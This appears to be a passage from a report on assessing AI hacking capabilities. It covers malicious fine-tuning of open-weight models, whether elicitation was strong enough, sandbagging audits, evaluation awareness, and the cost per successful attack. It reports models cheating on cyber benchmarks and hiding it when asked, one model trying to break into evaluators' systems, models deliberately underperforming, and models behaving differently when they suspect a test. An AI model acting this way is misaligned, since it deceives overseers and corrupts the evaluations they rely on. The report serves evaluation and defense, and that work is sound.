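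Neither headline is a good estimate of how much fine-tuning adds to a hacking agent in general. An assessor can avoid the confusion by separately reporting the gains from removing refusals, retraining, changing the scaffold and retrying, then testing all four together.

### What evaluators have tested since

Few developers have published tests like OpenAI's. Casper and colleagues examined the technical reports for ten widely downloaded families of language models released between January and October 2025. Only gpt-oss had a reported test of what happens when someone tampers with the model. Other developers may have run such tests without publishing them, and the survey doesn't cover models released since.

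Government institutes have tested newer open models for hacking, mostly without retraining them. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well as the best closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. AISI made no special effort to elicit the models' best performance and says it probably underestimated the open models slightly.

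In July 2026, AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Kimi K3, a model made by the Beijing company Moonshot AI. They published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) four days before Moonshot's deadline for releasing the weights. Moonshot later released the weights, according to TechInformed's *Open Weight AI Model Kimi K3 Completes Simulated Network Attack*.

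One test was ExploitBench, with 41 known flaws in the V8 engine. Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2, the strongest open model as of June, scored 24%. Kimi K3 never reached the most serious outcome, in which the attacker can run any code on the target, while on average the most capable models reached it in 20 of the 41 tasks.

The other test was "The Last Ones", AISI's simulated 32-step attack on a company. With 100 million tokens per run, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading American models. Kimi K3 completed the attack in one of ten runs. With so few runs, its true success rate could be from below 1% to about 45%.

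UK AISI and CAISI conclude that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own if someone tells it to and gives it initial access. The test used a simulated, undefended network with a planted route to the goal.

Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting any of this, so removing its refusals would probably add little to its hacking ability, as with gpt-oss. But the assessment reports no fine-tuning, and the institutes ran only some of their tests because of how Moonshot hosted the model. Kimi K3's scores are therefore a lower bound on what a skilled adversary could now do with the published weights.

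Some developers have become more cautious about publishing weights. Tse and colleagues report that Z.AI let selected security partners test GLM-5.3 before widening access and published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. In October 2026, Moonshot said it had reduced the offensive hacking ability of Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights it planned to publish, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026).

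Malicious fine-tuning is the natural way to check a reduction like Moonshot's. If a small amount of retraining restores the lost ability, a low score on the released version is weak evidence of what attackers can do. Tse and colleagues warn that a few steps of fine-tuning can often undo current methods for making models forget dangerous knowledge. Hacking is especially difficult because attackers and defenders need many of the same skills, so a developer can't easily remove the skills attackers use without also making the model less useful to defenders.

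### Comparing with what is already available

OpenAI gave more weight to marginal risk for gpt-oss than it had for earlier releases, because it would have little control over the model once the weights were public. The researchers concluded that the release might add a small amount of biological capability to what was already available but wouldn't significantly advance the frontier. This conclusion contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish the weights.

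The comparison was uneven because the researchers didn't retrain the rival open models. Suppose the retrained gpt-oss scores 60 on some test and the best rival, without retraining, scores 55, so gpt-oss seems to add 5 points. But if the same training would have raised the rival to 62, gpt-oss adds nothing to what a skilled adversary could already get.

Leaving the rival models without retraining probably overstates what gpt-oss added, and it also understates what an adversary could already do. In the example, an adversary could already reach 62, but the published comparison would show 55. Retraining every rival would be expensive, and OpenAI says it didn't have the capacity. Retraining only the strongest one would correct much of the error.

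An open model that scores a little below o3 could still add real risk, because an adversary can use it privately and permanently. An adversary can't download o3, and the version of o3 that OpenAI tested in biology had none of the public product's refusals. The most relevant baseline is what the adversary can get, which is the best open model after retraining, plus closed models to the extent that the adversary can get past their safeguards.

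The case for judging releases by marginal risk is strong. If attackers can already download an equally capable model, withholding another one barely affects them but deprives researchers and defenders of something useful. Defenders can run open models on their own systems and adapt them without sending sensitive data to another company. Relative measurements are also easier to trust. Nobody knows exactly which benchmark score corresponds to a successful attack, but if two models are given the same test under the same conditions, many of the test's flaws affect both.

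The weakness of this approach is that the baseline rises with every release. Suppose the best open model scores 50 on a test and a score of 80 would indicate serious danger. If every developer may exceed the best existing model by 3 points, ten releases can reach 80 even though each developer adds only a small amount. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge this problem and advise developers to consider absolute risk as well. Tse and colleagues also warn that small increases can add up, and recommend regular reviews of the cumulative trend.

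Kimi K3 was a fairly modest step up from GLM-5.2, scoring 8 percentage points higher on ExploitBench and getting six steps further on average in the simulated attack. But it also completed that attack once, which only closed models had done in the institutes' earlier tests. An absolute limit such as "no open release of a model that can complete this range" would catch that change, which a comparison of average scores would miss.

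Comparing open models with the closed frontier can be even more misleading. Tse and colleagues suggest lighter measures, such as simplified evaluation, for open models well below that frontier. Kimi K3 was "significantly below" the best closed models in the institutes' tests, yet it could carry out a complete attack on a weakly defended network. As closed models improve, open models can become more dangerous every year and still be well below the frontier. The framework also includes absolute "red lines" at which a developer should suspend a release, and these should take priority when they conflict with the comparison with the frontier.

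Absolute limits are hard to set because the point at which a model becomes dangerous depends on defenses as well as on the model. Tse and colleagues argue that the limit should be lower for an open model than for a closed one, because more people can modify an open model and nobody can monitor them. They also argue that the limit should depend on how much harm society can absorb, for example through better security software. Both adjustments are reasonable, but the paper leaves their size to the developer's judgment. A limit that only some developers accept may also just delay a capability until a less careful developer publishes it.

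A delay can still help if defenders use it. OpenAI concluded that GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, had reached the company's Critical threshold in hacking. If open models stayed four to seven months behind, one with similar abilities would appear between January and April 2027. AISI cautions that its measured gap doesn't predict whether open models will match the recent jumps by closed ones, so these dates are only a rough guide to how long defenders may have.

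Developers can reduce the problem of small steps by comparing each new model with both the best open model available now and the best one available at a fixed date. In the earlier example, the tenth release scores only 3 points above its predecessor but 30 above the fixed baseline. The first number estimates what withholding this model would prevent, and the second measures how far the whole series has moved. Neither establishes how much capability is too much, so the developer still needs an absolute limit, preferably one chosen before seeing the test results.

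## Judging whether the elicitation was strong enough

When a model scores below a danger limit, its developer may want to release it on the grounds that it can't do the dangerous task. A reviewer then has to decide whether the model lacks the ability or the testers failed to bring it out.

### Whether a test can establish a ceiling

In *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue that tests can establish a lower bound on a model's abilities but not an upper bound. Failing a test is only weak evidence that the model lacks an ability, because nobody has a principled way to check whether the testers elicited its best performance.

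The main example comes from hacking. On the benchmark CyberSecEval 2, GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited 5% of the buffer overflow flaws (a common kind of memory error). Google's Project Naptime then gave the same model a new scaffold, with which it exploited 71% of them in one attempt and all of them in several. A reviewer who had taken 5% as the model's limit would have underestimated it by a factor of 14 to 20.

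Models can also learn from their prompts. A model that narrowly fails every part of an attack may look safe, but it might manage those parts if its prompt included a manual or a few examples.

The usual reply is that an adversary, too, can use only the abilities that people know how to get out of a model. Barnett and Thiergart accept this for misuse. Evaluators then have to be better than attackers at bringing out dangerous abilities, but they don't have to find the most the model can do. The reply doesn't cover AI systems that act on their own, which might use abilities that no evaluator found.

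Evaluators have some advantages over attackers. They can test a version of the model without safety training, and they can fine-tune it. They lose these advantages if someone steals the weights or the developer publishes them. Evaluators can probably outdo amateurs, but they may not match a state hacking agency, and they can't easily find out how good such an agency is because its abilities are secret. Barnett and Thiergart suggest that a strong agency may not bother with a model that is less capable than its own staff. That was more reassuring in 2024 than it is today, because models now find and exploit unknown flaws in hardened software.

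The reply works, but it changes the claim from "the model cannot do this" to "this adversary could not get the model to do this". A test can support only the second claim, so a reviewer should ask the developer to make that one.

### How much effort is enough

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, sets a similar standard. Evaluators should look for the score that a motivated attacker could reach with a comparable amount of fine-tuning, prompting and computing. But evaluators can always find another way to improve a model, so the right amount of effort "remains an open question". A developer could put in more effort than any attacker would, but Google DeepMind thinks this is probably too conservative and that the extra effort would be better put into other safety work.

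Whether it is sensible for a developer to outspend an attacker depends on the attacker's budget. Outspending an adversary who has $36 of compute costs a developer almost nothing, so there is little excuse for not doing it. But nobody can expect a developer, each time it releases a model, to outspend a state operation with a budget of up to $1 billion.

A developer can allow for stronger attackers by setting its limit well below the score that would indicate real danger. It's hard to say how large this margin should be. To allow for another twentyfold jump like Project Naptime's, the limit would have to be a twentieth of the dangerous score. But Google DeepMind attributes that jump to tools and step-by-step reasoning, among other techniques, and both are now standard. A smaller margin is easier to defend if the testers had already used every well-known technique.

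### Testing the elicitation method itself

Evaluators can test an elicitation method on a model that they know has a hidden ability. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) trained models to answer as well as they could when the prompt contained a password, and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. They then tried to recover the hidden ability without the password.

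Because the researchers knew the score with the password, they could tell how much of the ability they had recovered. A simple way to express this is:

recovery = (score after elicitation − locked score) / (score with password − locked score)

If a model scores 10% when locked, 60% with the password and 50% after elicitation, the method has recovered 80% of the hidden ability.

The main experiments used models with about 7 billion parameters on four kinds of task: writing code, solving mathematics problems, answering multiple-choice questions, and explaining the mistake in a piece of code.

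| What the testers had | How much they recovered |
|---|---|
| A few good worked answers | Most of the ability on tasks with long answers, often from a single example. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred. |
| Good answers from one locked subject area | Usually as much as with answers from all areas |
| Answers from a weaker model | Only part of the ability, however many answers they used |
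| No answers, but a way to mark the model's attempts | Most of the ability in coding and explaining mistakes, but much less in mathematics |

In the last case, the researchers used reinforcement learning. It failed when the locked model almost never got anything right, because there was almost nothing to reward.

Both weaknesses matter for tests of dangerous abilities. Testers may have few expert examples of serious attacks for fine-tuning, and if a model is better than any human expert, nobody can write examples that match its ability. Greenblatt and colleagues note that Anthropic had tested Claude 3 by fine-tuning it on examples from an earlier Claude, which may have brought out only part of what the newer model could do. With reinforcement learning, a model that scores zero on a cyber range, as gpt-oss did, would have no success to build on unless the testers also rewarded partial progress.

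A good result with a password-locked model doesn't guarantee that the elicitation method will work elsewhere. The lock is a simple rule, and an ability that is hidden for another reason may be harder to reach. In a small experiment with toy models, those locked from the start of training needed two to four times as much data to unlock as those locked afterward. Password-locking also tests only whether evaluators can recover an ability that the right prompt would reveal, so it can't estimate what a new tool or a long training run would add.

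### Later tests with deliberate opponents

Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, made the test harder by having one team try to fool another. Sandbagging means hiding one's true ability. A red team built five models from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. Two underperformed on certain tests, and three were harmless but had odd habits, such as using too many double negatives. A blue team had to identify the two that underperformed.

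The blue team first spent up to 160 person-hours reading transcripts, trying prompts and examining the models' internal activity. It classified only one of the five models correctly. With up to 80 more hours and permission to train the models, it got two right, which is slightly worse than guessing.

Recovering the hidden ability was much easier than detecting that a model was hiding it. Training on a single correct worked answer from the relevant test restored full performance in both underperforming models. The same training also improved some of the harmless models, so the blue team couldn't treat improvement as proof of sandbagging. Someone reviewing a claim that a model lacks an ability can mostly ignore this problem, because an adversary could get the higher score whether or not the model was sandbagging.

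The choice of training examples was critical. Training the models on tasks where they weren't hiding anything did not work, and neither did training them not to refuse. Greenblatt and colleagues had also found that training on examples from subjects they had never locked did little to unlock the others. Fine-tuning therefore supports a report's claim only if it covered the same kind of task as the claim.

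The red team had trained its models directly to underperform. A model that chose to hide an ability might also resist the training meant to reveal it. *Exploration Hacking* (2026) studies one way this could happen, in which a model avoids trying the approaches that reinforcement learning would reward. Because of this risk, a reviewer should give more weight to a test that used good worked examples as well as rewards.

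### The inability safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risk is acceptable. Operators of nuclear plants, aircraft and railways already write them. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) shows how to argue that a model can't cause unacceptable harm through hacking, even with no safeguards. It divides this claim into narrower ones until evidence can support each directly. It also lists "defeaters", which are reasons why a claim might be false despite the evidence.

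The template's main example is a technical non-expert who wants to find and exploit flaws in critical national infrastructure. The developer has to show that the model wouldn't raise this person to the next level, "cybersecurity apprentice". The table summarizes the argument.

| Claim | Evidence | What could defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Tests cover conventional attacks, and monitoring will catch new kinds | Monitoring, plus plans for revising the case and for taking the model offline | Harm may come too fast, and the developer may be reluctant to withdraw a product |
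| The developer has tested the easiest ways to cause serious harm | Outside research and review by experts | Governments keep some methods of attack secret |
| CTF tasks predict real ability, and the pass mark separates a non-expert from an apprentice | Experiments with people at each level, and expert judgment | The developer may pick tasks that the model fails, and skills may be more dangerous in combination |
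| The model scores below the pass mark | Test results and independent review | Mistakes in running the tests or interpreting the results |
| The testers elicited as much as this adversary could | Transcripts, fine-tuning, outside review, and a watch on public leaderboards | Attackers may have better methods or data that they keep to themselves |
| The model did not deliberately underperform | Fine-tuning, and steady progress from earlier models | Poor training examples, or a sudden jump in the model's ability to deceive |

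The argument needs all six of these claims to be true. Goemans and colleagues treat each as true or false, but suggest that developers could assign probabilities instead. If a reviewer gave each claim a 90% chance of being true, and the claims were independent, the chance that all six were true would be only 53%. It therefore makes sense to look for the weakest claim first, because extra elicitation can't make up for CTF tasks that predict real attacks poorly.

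The template starts with the easiest attacks because a model that can't help with those is unlikely to help with harder ones. That reasoning is less convincing for a model whose abilities are uneven. Such a model might find serious flaws but describe them in a way that only a professional could use. So a reviewer should expect at least one test that assumes a skilled attacker.

For skilled attackers, the template calls for state-of-the-art elicitation. It suggests that testers keep revising the prompts, scaffold and training on separate practice tasks until further work brings little improvement and they see no more spurious failures, meaning failures with a trivial cause such as a badly formatted command. Checking for spurious failures is a useful addition to checking whether improvement has levelled off.

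The template has become harder to use for the most capable models. OpenAI can't argue that GPT-6 Astra is incapable of harmful hacking, because it rates the model's hacking ability as Critical. The argument is still available for weaker models and for other kinds of harm.

### Scores that are too low

Refusals are one of the easiest causes of a low score to identify, because evaluators can count them. But a refusal rate near zero doesn't prove that the model is performing as well as it can. Taylor and colleagues warn that training against open refusals could produce a model that complies but gives poor answers. Evaluators can check for this by training the model on a few correct answers and seeing whether its score rises.

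Missing or badly designed tools are another common cause, as Project Naptime showed. A reviewer can often spot these problems by reading a sample of failed runs.

Evaluators have a harder time ruling out that a model underperformed because it suspected a test. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases, so evaluators can no longer assume that a model won't notice. However, the 96% figure isn't evidence that the model's hacking scores were too low, because an alignment evaluation tests how a model behaves rather than what it can do, and a model can consider that it might be in a test without acting differently.

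Anthropic used a narrower measure, looking for cases where the model's internal activity linked awareness of a test to a choice it made. It found this in 43% of its audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 32% to 36% for three other recent models. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026), cheema objects that Anthropic says little about how the awareness changed the model's behavior, or by how much. The objection is fair, because a model that suspects a test might hold back, but it might also work harder or follow the rules more closely.

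Evaluators can measure how much a model's behavior changes when it knows it is being tested by running the same task with and without a sentence that says so. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), peralice added one sentence telling the model that the task was part of a benchmark on agent behavior. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while the older Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. The results are tentative because the experiment took a couple of days, used a single environment and measured cheating, not ability. But evaluators could easily use the same design in a hacking test.

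Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists two related limitations of its assessment: the company's models may have stronger covert capabilities, and may recognize tests more often, than the company believes.

Goemans and colleagues consider deliberate underperformance less relevant to misuse than to cases where an AI system acts against its developer. That is true only if the model would also underperform when helping a criminal. If it underperforms only when it suspects a test, the developer's evaluation would underestimate what a criminal could get from it.

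### Scores that are too high

Cheating can inflate scores. In *Every Model Cheats*, a study for the security company Dreadnode, Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues (2026) ran 22 models on 23 medium-difficulty tasks from the Cybench benchmark. The agents had web access, and people had already published solutions to many such competition tasks. The researchers counted it as cheating if an agent searched online for a task's solution or looked for the flag in its own test environment. A second model and a pattern-matching program checked every transcript, and a person resolved the remaining disagreements.

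The researchers ran each model once under each of three conditions: with no instruction about cheating, with a plain request not to cheat, and with a strict warning that cheating would count as failure. The solve rate in the table counts only passes with no sign of cheating.

| Instruction | Tasks with attempted cheating | Pass rate | Passes that involved cheating | Solve rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
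| None | 33.0% | 41.5% | 37.1% | 26.1% |
| Plain request | 18.6% | 42.2% | 14.7% | 36.0% |
| Strict warning | 8.5% | 36.6% | 5.9% | 34.4% |

With no instruction, 21 of the 22 models cheated on at least one task. An earlier audit found cheating in only 3.4% of successful Cybench runs. The results differ partly because Kouremetis and colleagues counted any search that named the challenge or competition as cheating, even if it found no solution. Some passes they counted as cheating may therefore have been mostly the agent's own work.

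The 26.1% solve rate understates the models' ability, since it rose by about 10 percentage points when the researchers asked the agents not to cheat. Without that request, Claude Opus 4.8 passed 19 tasks, but only 8 of them without cheating. With it, the model passed 20, all without cheating. An evaluator who left out the request and counted cheated passes as failures would have reported 35% for a model that could solve at least 87% of the tasks.

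Cheating can also waste a run. With no instruction, the agents tried to cheat in 167 runs and still failed in 89 of them. Some of those 89 runs might have succeeded if the agents had spent that time on the task. The best response to a run with cheating is therefore to close off the shortcut and run the task again.

Warnings are an easy way to reduce cheating, but they don't eliminate it: eight models still had at least one cheated pass after the strict warning. That warning also tells the model that it is in a monitored evaluation, which could itself affect performance. Opus 4.8 solved 14 tasks after the strict warning, six fewer than after the plain request. The researchers treat differences of up to four tasks as noise, so this drop may be real, although one or two differences larger than four could easily occur by chance among 22 models. Using unpublished tasks avoids the problem and lets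 the agent keep the web access that a real attacker would have.

AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model it checked tried to cheat on its hacking tests. When asked, the models often failed to mention what they had done, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often left it out too. AISI therefore has people read transcripts before it publishes a capability result.

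Some cheating is itself evidence of hacking ability. In one AISI test that a setup error had made impossible to solve, the model ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's evaluation systems. The attempt failed, but a pass-or-fail score would have recorded only an unsolved task.

An inflated score doesn't weaken a claim of inability if it is still below the limit, but it can distort a comparison between models. Suppose an older model passes 50 of 100 tasks, 20 of them by cheating, and a new model passes 55 without cheating. The new model seems to add only 5 tasks, but the real difference could be as large as 25. Kouremetis and colleagues found that none of the four companies in their study that test for hacking (Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI) reported checking those results for cheating.

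### A reviewer's checklist

The developer should choose the adversary and the elicitation plan before testing, so that it can't adjust them to fit the result. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) recommends registering in advance how the elicitation effort will match the attacker's skill.

Details about how a company carried out its elicitation matter more than a list of techniques. Stelling and colleagues scored one company's framework 75% on how well it justified its elicitation, because it linked the effort to attackers' resources and named several techniques. They still wanted to know what resources the company assumed attackers had and how much compute it used for fine-tuning.

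Outside evaluators should also disclose the terms they worked under. In its summary of a pre-release test of Claude Mythos 5.2's ability to do AI research, METR (2026) states that it had API access and some information from Anthropic, that it was not paid, and that Anthropic could review and edit the text before METR approved it. METR also gives the model version and the date of its observations.

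| The report should disclose | Discount the claim if |
|---|---|
| The exact ability, and the adversary's skill, access, budget and number of attempts | It says only that "the model cannot do this" |
| The version tested, the date, and any differences from the released model | The developer trained the model further after the test |
| Which safeguards were on, and how often the model refused | Refusals count as failures |
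| The tools and scaffold, and how the testers improved them | The testers tried one simple scaffold, or left out aids that are in common use |
| Tokens and attempts per task, with the success rate at several budgets | The score was still rising when the budget ran out |
| The training method, its computing cost, and the number and source of worked examples | The training covered different tasks, or the examples came from a weaker model |
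| How much of a known hidden ability the same method recovers | Nobody has tried the method on a model with a known hidden ability |
| The causes of failure in a sample of unsuccessful runs | Many runs failed because of formatting, time limits or early stopping |
| How often the model suspected a test, and how its score changed with and without a cue | The report gives only the first figure |
| Pass rate, solve rate, and results of repeating the cheated runs with the shortcut closed | Nobody read the transcripts, or the solve rate counts cheated passes as failures |
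| The pass mark, the human results behind it, and the margin below it | The developer set the pass mark after seeing the score |
| Who ran the test, who paid, who could edit the report, and who reviewed the transcripts | Only the developer has seen the evidence |

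## Setting success rates against the cost of an attack

If a model breaks into a system once in 60 attempts and each attempt costs $4, an attacker who can keep trying should expect to pay about $240 for a break-in. Many criminals could afford that, even though the model looks weak on a capability test. An assessor needs to know what the attempts cost and what the attacker would gain to judge how dangerous a success rate is.

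### Cost per success

Cost per success is the average cost of an attempt divided by the success rate. Irregular's *When Success Rates Mislead* recommends reporting it alongside the success rate. On one of the firm's cryptography challenges, a leading model succeeded in 1.7% of runs at an average of $3.81 each, or $224 per success. On a longer network attack, the model succeeded in 4.16% of runs at $40.18 each, or $965 per success.

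The successful runs cost only $2.87 and $7.15, because the agent stops when it reaches the goal, while failed runs often continue to the limit. Attackers also have to pay for failed runs, so an evaluator who reported only the cost of successful runs would understate the cost of solving the cryptography challenge by a factor of 78.

Cost per success is an average, and a particular attacker may pay much more or less. If attempts are independent and succeed 1.7% of the time, an attacker has an even chance of succeeding within 41 attempts ($156), but a 5% chance of still having no success after 175 ($667). The estimate is also unreliable when successes are rare. A rate of 4.16%, for example, could come from a single success in 24 runs, in which case the true rate could be anywhere from 0.1% to 21%, and the cost per success anywhere from about $190 to $38,000.

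If every run fails, Irregular asks evaluators to report how much they spent before stopping, since a task still unsolved after $10,000 is very different from one abandoned after $2. The amount spent also gives a rough lower bound on the cost per success. When a large number n of similar runs all fail, the true success rate is probably below 3/n (at 95% confidence), so the cost per success is probably more than a third of the total spent. After $10,000 of failed runs, this lower bound is about $3,300.

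Irregular suggests treating a challenge as practically solved once the cost per success is manageable. This is reasonable when the attacker has many possible targets, can retry freely and risks little by failing. It works badly when the target is stateful, because the first failure may alert the defenders and end the attack.

### Why the cheapest budget is not the worst case

Cost per success depends on how long evaluators let each run continue. In their joint experiment with large budgets, AISI and Irregular found that this cost fell and then rose as the budget increased. With a very small budget, almost no runs succeed, so each success is expensive. A larger budget gives more runs time to finish. Eventually, most of the runs still going have made a fatal error or hit a problem the model can't solve, and more computing only adds to the cost of those failures.

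Even runs with large token or turn budgets were cheap by an attacker's standards. AISI's runs of up to 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average and less than $60 at most. Irregular's runs of up to 1,000 turns averaged less than $1 on easier challenges and up to $20 on most hard ones, with a few approaching $100.

The success rate of AISI's illustrative model rises from 5% to 30% with a larger token budget. At hypothetical prices, the long run costs $10 and the short one costs proportionally less.

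| Tokens per run | Cost per run | Success rate | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 million | $0.40 | 5% | $8 |
| 50 million | $10 | 30% | $33 |

On 100 tasks, the short runs produce 5 successes for $40 and the long runs produce 30 for $1,000. The additional 25 successes cost $960, or about $38 each.

An attacker who would accept any of many possible victims should use short runs. An attacker who wants one particular target may need long runs, because some tasks can't be completed in short ones. AISI suggests estimating capability without overspending by finding the budget at which cost per success is lowest. This is a good way to find the cheapest attack, but an assessor who tested only at that budget would measure a 5% success rate in this example and miss the 30% rate.

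### Exploits per $1,000

*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 898 known flaws in real software, including a browser engine and the Linux kernel. For each flaw, the agent received the source code, an input that triggers the flaw, and a target it could reset. It had two hours to build an exploit that ran code without permission. The last column of the table follows from the average costs the researchers report.

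| Model | Exploits | Average cost of a successful run | Average cost of all runs | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 120 | $22.99 | $34.55 | $259 |
| GPT-5.4 | 54 | $12.20 | $25.43 | $423 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 7 | $8.64 | $3.40 | $436 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 12 | $8.56 | $9.02 | $675 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15 | $8.08 | $21.76 | $1,303 |
| GLM-5.1 | 4 | $3.75 | $6.39 | $1,435 |

GLM-5.1 had the cheapest successful runs but the highest cost per success. Opus 4.7 often ended runs early after classifying a flaw as unexploitable, which kept the cost of its failed runs low. Its cost per success was therefore close to GPT-5.4's, although GPT-5.4 produced nearly eight times as many exploits.

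Wang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *DoGNAVY-Exploit*, turned the measure upside down and calculated how many exploits an attacker gets for $1,000:

E = (1,000 / C) × (S / 869)

C is the average cost per task, S is the number of tasks solved through the intended flaw, and 869 is the number of tasks in the version of the benchmark the researchers used. The first fraction is the number of tasks the attacker can attempt for $1,000, and the second is the share the agent solves. The figures for GPT-5.6 Sol in the last row come from the same formula and their cost estimate of about $147 per task.

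| Setup | Tasks solved | Cost per task | Exploits per $1,000 | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 with the DoGNAVY scaffold | 79 | $4.80 | 18.94 | $53 |
| GLM-5.3 with the DoGNAVY scaffold | 157 | $20.91 | 8.64 | $116 |
| GPT-5.5 with OpenAI's Codex CLI | 129 | $35.43 | 4.19 | $239 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with OpenAI's Codex CLI | 293 | about $147 | 2.3 | $436 |

E depends only on the ratio of success rate to cost, so a system that solves fewer tasks can still rank first if it is cheap enough. GPT-5.5 solved 1.6 times as many tasks as the GLM-5.2 setup but cost 7.4 times as much per task, so the ratio for GLM-5.2 is 4.5 times higher. GPT-5.6 Sol solved the most tasks but has the lowest ratio.

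The scaffold accounts for some of this result. In DoGNAVY, a planner proposes several routes to an exploit, other agents test them in parallel, and the system supplies expert security knowledge at each stage. On 40 tasks with GLM-5.3, removing that knowledge cut the number solved from 30 to 24 and raised costs by 85%, so each success cost about 2.3 times as much. These figures exclude the cost of building the scaffold and writing down the knowledge, which an attacker would have to pay for or copy. GPT-5.5 might also do better in the same scaffold.

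The comparison has another weakness. Wang, Guo and colleagues tested GLM-5.2 on only 225 tasks, which their security experts selected, and counted the others as failures. This avoids overstating its successes, but it assumes the untested tasks would have cost no more than the tested ones. Even if GLM-5.2 failed all the untested tasks, they would have to cost nearly $28 each to erase its lead over GPT-5.5, so the ranking of those two setups is fairly safe.

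Cheaper models also do well on other benchmarks. *CyberChainBench* (2026) tests agents on flaws in smart contracts, which are programs that hold and transfer cryptocurrency. The open-weight DeepSeek V4 got an exploit score of 36.6% at $0.37 per case, while Claude Opus 4.7 got 42.3% at $4.45 per case.

An attacker with $1,000 who would accept any exploit would do best with the GLM-5.2 setup. But running that setup once on the whole benchmark would cost only about $4,200, and rerunning it on the tasks it failed might add little. An attacker with $128,000 could run GPT-5.6 Sol on the whole benchmark and get 293 exploits. Assessors should therefore publish the total number of tasks solved alongside the number solved per $1,000, preferably by type of target, because a flaw in an operating system can be worth far more than one in an obscure program.

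### Costs that benchmarks leave out

Agents in ExploitGym are given a flaw to exploit, whereas a real attacker has to find a target worth attacking. Anthropic used smart contracts to measure how much difference this makes. Its agents first attacked 405 contracts that people had previously exploited, and succeeded on 207, taking a simulated $550.1 million. Anthropic notes that nobody can calculate a profit from these results, because the researchers chose contracts they knew were vulnerable.

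The agents then searched 2,849 recent contracts and found two new flaws, worth $3,694 in simulation. Running GPT-5 for the search cost $3,476. The Decoder puts the net gain at $109 per exploit. CryptoSlate's *AI agents spend just $1.22 to shatter smart contract security* puts the cost at $1.22 per contract checked and $1,738 per vulnerable contract found, and adds that attackers could screen contracts first. If screening cost nothing and removed half the contracts without losing either flaw, the total profit would rise from $218 to $1,956.

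Screening becomes much harder as profitable targets become rarer. In *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale*, Herley (2016) considers this problem central to the economics of online crime. Suppose a screening method picks out 90% of profitable targets and wrongly picks 1% of the others. If one target in 100 is profitable, about 48% of those selected will be. If only one in 100,000 is profitable, the figure drops to 0.09%, and the attacker wastes nearly all of the money spent on attacks.

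Defenses also raise the cost of an attack. Wang, Schiller and colleagues switched off standard protections for their main test, then repeated the solved tasks with the protections on. GPT-5.5's successes fell from 120 to 21. If its runs cost the same as before, its cost per success would rise from $259 to about $1,480.

The researchers also had OpenAI disable its safety filters. With the filters on and the standard prompt, GPT-5.5 made no progress toward an exploit on any task. Attackers who use a closed model must therefore also pay to get past its safeguards. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) found that this cost varies more than a hundredfold between models. It estimates the cost at $58 for one model and $278 for another, while two others withstood all the tests. An attacker can spread the cost over many targets until the company fixes the weakness.

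Attackers also need servers, accounts and a way to turn access into money. Herley argues that this last step is usually harder than people assume. Banks can reverse most fraudulent transfers, so thieves who steal bank passwords rely on "money mules", people who receive the stolen money and pass it on in a form that nobody can reverse. Each mule is useful only once or twice, so thieves are limited by how many mules they can recruit rather than by how many passwords they can steal. Herley's evidence is old. Ransomware gangs avoid this problem by making victims pay them directly, but they still have to launder the money.

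### When an attack pays

Herley's condition for a financially motivated attack is that the average gain must exceed the cost, counting failed attempts and every expense from finding the victim to collecting the money. A simple version that separates out detection is:

expected profit per attempt = p(1 − d)V − c − dL

- p is the probability that the attempt would succeed if nobody detected it.
- d is the probability that defenders detect the attempt in time to stop it.
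- V is what the attacker keeps from a success, after laundering.
- c is the cost of the attempt, including computing.
- L is what the attacker loses if detected, such as servers and accounts that need replacing.

With p = 0.3, d = 0.5, V = $1,000, c = $10 and L = $200, the attacker expects to gain $150, spend $10 and lose $100 through detection, for a profit of $40. Free computing would raise the profit to only $50, while halving the chance of detection would raise it to $165.

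The attack becomes unprofitable when d reaches (pV − c)/(pV + L), which is 58% in this example. Free computing would raise that threshold only to 60%. The loss L matters much more, because without it defenders would have to detect 97% of attempts to make the attack unprofitable. Bashir, Shamszaman and colleagues (2026), in *Network Reciprocity Shapes Evolutionary Cybersecurity Dynamics*, derive a similar rule for a model with no such loss, in which attacking becomes unprofitable once the chance of a successful defense exceeds 1 minus the ratio of cost to benefit. As computing gets cheaper, that threshold approaches 100%. Defenders who only block attacks, without imposing a loss on the attacker, will therefore find it increasingly hard to make attacks unprofitable.

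Detection can also reverse the ranking of short and long runs. The short run in the earlier example, which succeeds 5% of the time and costs $0.40, had the lower cost per success. Against the monitored target, the attacker loses about $75 per short run, because they risk the same $200 for a much smaller chance of success. To break even, the attacker would need to gain about $4,000 from each success with short runs, compared with $733 with long ones. Short runs may be harder to detect, however, so an assessor should measure d separately for each budget.

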